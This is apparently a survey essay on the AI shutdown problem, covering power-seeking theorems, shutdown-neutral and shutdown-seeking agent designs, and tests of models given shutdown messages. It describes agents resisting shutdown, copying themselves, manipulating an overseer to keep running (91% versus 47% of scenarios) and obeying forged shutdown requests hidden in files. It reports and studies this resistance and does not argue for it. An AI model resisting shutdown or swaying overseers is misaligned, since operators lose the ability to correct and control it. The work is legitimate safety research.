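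The agent's choice then depends on the sign of the rewards. If they lie between 0 and 1, any action with a nonzero value has a positive value, so the agent prefers it to certain death. If every reward is at least −1 and below 0, any action that might leave the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent prefers certain death. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step, with a reward of 0.5 if it does and γ = 0.99. The value of carrying on satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.99V), which gives 4.1. With a reward of −0.5 it is −4.1, while the value of dying is still 0. As in episodic pole-balancing, this constant shift in the rewards reverses the agent's choice unless the designer also shifts the value of the ending.

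These proofs are about an agent that already knows its environment, whereas AIXI has to learn about its environment within a single life. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 1 to 194. If the environment is in fact the dangerous one, only the agent's death would correct its belief, and it can't learn from that. (The agents in earlier sections don't have this problem because they train on many episodes, including the endings.) The agent becomes falsely confident only about risks it has taken. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

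Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. They admit that this agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

### Counting the rewards that favour shutdown

For AIXI, death has a fixed value of zero. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead give the shutdown state its own reward, like any other state, and ask how many reward functions make it the best state to be in. Their main results concern agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. For such an agent, only where it ends up matters, not the rewards it collects along the way.

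Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which leads only to itself, or go through a doorway into a room. The room has two spots, A and B, and the agent can stay at either one or move between them, but it can't go back through the doorway. Now distribute the rewards 1, 2 and 3 over the three places in every possible way:

| Shutdown | Spot A | Spot B | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
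| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Spot A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Spot A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Spot B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Spot B |

Shutdown is best in two cases out of six, and it would be best in one out of ten if the room had nine spots. Turner and colleagues generalise this to any state where an agent can stay forever, provided that it could also stay forever somewhere else. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour ending up elsewhere as favour that state. An agent can pass through other such states on its way, but it can't leave shutdown, so an agent that does best elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. By the same reasoning, most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man favour staying alive at the start, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

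The result depends on the agent being far-sighted. With γ = 0, the agent in the example would compare the shutdown state only with the doorway, and each would have the higher reward in half of all cases.

How often avoiding shutdown is best also changes if the shutdown state always has reward 0, as with a terminal flag. If the reward at each spot is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, shutdown is best only when every spot has a negative reward. The chance of that is 1 in 4 with two spots and 1 in 512 with nine, so avoidance becomes even more common. But if we know the designer uses only penalties, shutdown is always best, regardless of the number of spots.

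In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply similar reasoning to a trained agent in a new situation. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward each time it returns to that state. They prove that if shutdown is the best choice, swapping the two rewards makes it a bad one. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the agent can occupy the recurrent state on every step, doing so is worth 100 times that state's reward after discounting. With a reward of 150 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, shutdown is worth 150 and the recurrent state is worth 100. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and the recurrent state is worth 15,000.

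The proof relies on 100 visits being worth more than one, which is true only when the reward is positive. If the reward is −1 for shutdown and −2 for each visit to the recurrent state, shutdown has the higher return (−1 versus −200). It still does after the rewards are swapped (−2 versus −100).

### The Dreamland objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the count over reward functions depends on modelling shutdown as a single state. He replaces that state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two spots, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 12. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose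 to go there.

Thorstad sees two ways to respond. One is to accept the conclusion, but then designers could deal with agents that avoid shutdown by offering them a Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the number of states someone draws would no longer show what the agent is likely to do.

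The objection applies to a model in which every state gets its own reward. If all ten states in Dreamland had reward 0, as an absorbing state does under the terminal flag convention, splitting shutdown into ten states would change nothing. An agent that could earn a positive average reward in the room would avoid shutdown whether it was one state or ten. Setting these rewards to 0 removes only part of the difficulty, because the chance that the agent can earn a positive average still depends on how many spots the room has and how their rewards are distributed.

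Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards shows much about any actual agent. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad raises the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all reward functions consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never seen one.

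Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when we have no other information, and that designers do try to specify good rewards, though rewards without the bad incentives may be hard to find. Their theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments, but they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. The count is therefore good evidence about rewards picked at random, but it doesn't show how closely training resembles a random pick.

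### Agents with no preference about when they end

A designer could try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it a shutdown reward equal to the value of continuing. If continuing is worth 80, a reward of 79 still leaves the agent with a reason to resist, and a reward of 81 gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The reward must also change whenever the value of continuing does. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two are always equal.

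Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an indifference that doesn't need such fine adjustment. His agents have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent up to shutdown) of the same length. By his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. His agent always chooses the better of two 20-step trajectories, but it chooses at random between a 3-step trajectory and a 20-step one, even if either one is improved.

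This pattern is unusual, but people show a mild form of it. Someone may waver between pistachio and mint ice cream, still waver when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, and yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of values can represent this, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, although one is worth more than the other. For the same reason, no choice of terminal value produces Thornley's agent.

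Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and learns that its operators want to shut it down. It can allow this, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| Shutdown comes after | If it allows shutdown | If it resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| 2 steps | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
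| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing it yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each number of steps it might last. If it lasts one step, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it lasts two steps, 3 instead of 2. It therefore always allows shutdown.

Resisting tends to lead to a longer life, but both options leave some chance of either length, so the agent need not choose between them at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never rule out any length completely, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. He adds that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe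 the ice cream seller to change the odds.

The protection depends on resistance losing the agent paperclips overall. Suppose resisting also gave the agent a machine that raised its two-step total from 2 paperclips to 5. Thornley's fuller theory has the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, which here means adding the paperclip totals for the two lengths. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent resists. It does so to get the machine rather than to live longer, but the operators still have an agent that resists shutdown.

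### Training for same-length preferences

An agent that always knows which state it is in has a best policy that involves no randomness, so ordinary training doesn't produce random choices between lengths. Cullen and colleagues get around this by having the agent play the same small grid 32 times without being able to remember how long its earlier runs lasted. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, its reward is

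λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, i is the number of the current run, a counts the earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Because of the division by m, a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1 before the first factor is applied. The first factor penalizes repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that chose the short run twice has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses short again and by 1.11 if it chooses long. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers proved that the best policy under this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

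Cullen and colleagues tested the trained agents on new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the length it chose. Neutrality runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for one that chooses two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
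|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, a related algorithm | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All three had a neutrality of 0 with the ordinary reward. The new reward also made the grid agents more useful, perhaps because their random choices kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

In another test, the language model could keep itself running by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary version did so in 91% of 100 scenarios and the new version in 47%. Cullen and colleagues report this as a sign that the new version is easier to shut down, but it is weak support for the theory. Staying under oversight was the better option at each length, so an agent of Thornley's kind should have influenced the overseer in none of the scenarios. A model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would have done so in about as many scenarios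 as the new version did.

Thorstad's companion paper criticises the goal itself. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off with the money. The dodger forgets that paying his taxes makes jail less likely. The agent likewise makes the best of each possible lifespan but ignores its influence on which one it gets. Thorstad's example is a grid that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collect both coins, while the neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the long run were worth 100 coins and the short one 2, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100, and the loss would grow with the value of the long run.

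Thornley had already answered a version of this charge. In his example, a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. The driver could reason that not paying is better whether the windshield ends up intact or smashed. Thornley says this reasoning fails because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, and the driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This argument defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may well care how long it runs. In the corridor, an agent of this kind would have no preference between falling into the pit after 3 steps and reaching the goal after 20. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the everyday sense,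 which they plan to test. Thornley expects the agents to be useful in the everyday sense too, because they would act like people who are certain they can't affect their chance of dying. Such people might not wear seat belts, but they still work hard.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

A designer could make shutdown the agent's only goal instead of removing the preference. According to Cullen and colleagues, Martin and colleagues suggest agents that do useful work in order to be switched off, and so do Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). The design is the same as in the maze where the robot loses 1 point of reward at every step until it escapes. Here, the operators control the exit and open it when the work is done.

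It has the same weakness as a maze with a pit. If the work takes 100 steps and the agent can find another way to switch itself off in 5, it prefers −5 to −100. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the agent of Martin and colleagues would shut down immediately if it could, and Thornley doubts that such agents would be very useful. Blocking the agent's access to its own switch doesn't fully solve this, because the agent could still misbehave until its operators switched it off.

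One reply is that this is a good way to fail. Thorstad's definition of the problem omits the usual requirement that an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The reply is convincing only if the agent can't get itself switched off faster by doing harm than by doing its job. Cullen and colleagues also mention a milder proposal, in which the agent has goals for a limited period and prefers to shut down afterwards. It would then have a reason to finish its work first, much as the Crafter agent collected its achievements before it walked into the lava.

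### What a terminal state leaves out

All these models treat shutdown as a state that the agent enters or avoids. In practice, shutdown usually begins with a message, which may be genuine or forged, and the agent may obey, postpone or refuse it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted such messages into recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks. It tested seven language models in 63,000 situations and gave them a tool for checking whether a request really came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7%.

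Without the tool, the rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A model's willingness to stop thus depends heavily on whether it trusts the message, and modelling shutdown as a terminal state includes no counterpart to that trust.

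The models sometimes carried on for reasons other than doubt about the message. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the refusals and delays came after the tool had confirmed the request. The models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. They complied most readily when told that the team had cancelled the task, which meant that finishing it would achieve nothing. This fits the rule that an agent stops when it has nothing more to gain by continuing, but a model's stated reasons don't establish that it weighs its options this way.

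Thorstad notes that an agent that cares about people's wishes should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that continuing could be disastrous, and lower its estimate of what continuing is worth. It might then agree to stop even though it would have preferred to carry on had nobody asked. Thornley's answer to such approaches is that designers may fail to make an agent care about people's wishes, and he offers his proposal as a further defence for that case.

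The possibility of a restart also changes the value of shutdown. If the operators switch an agent off overnight and resume its task in the morning, the shutdown is a truncation, and the agent loses only time. Suppose continuing is worth 80 and there is an even chance of a restart from the same position. Ignoring the delay, shutdown is then worth 40 instead of 0, so the agent has half as much reason to resist. If the agent expects penalties and continuing is worth −80, shutdown is worth −40 instead of 0, so it is a less dependable way to escape them.

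If an agent can copy itself, it is unclear which shutdown counts as the end of the episode. Thornley lists copying itself to new servers among the ways an agent might resist shutdown. If ten copies pursue the same goal, switching one off leaves nine running and hardly changes the chance of achieving the goal. Thornley's proposal would therefore need a rule for which copy's shutdown ends a trajectory. If only the original's shutdown counts, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to create copies however long it runs itself, because the copies would make paperclips too.

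Finally, an agent's effects can outlast it. Giving the terminal state a value of zero is accurate for an agent that cares only about the rewards it receives, since it receives none once it is off. But if an agent cares about the number of paperclips in the world and has built a factory that will make 10 a day for another 100 days, the terminal state is worth 1,000 paperclips to it. Such an agent might resist shutdown until the factory is running and then allow it, and the operators would still have to stop the factory.
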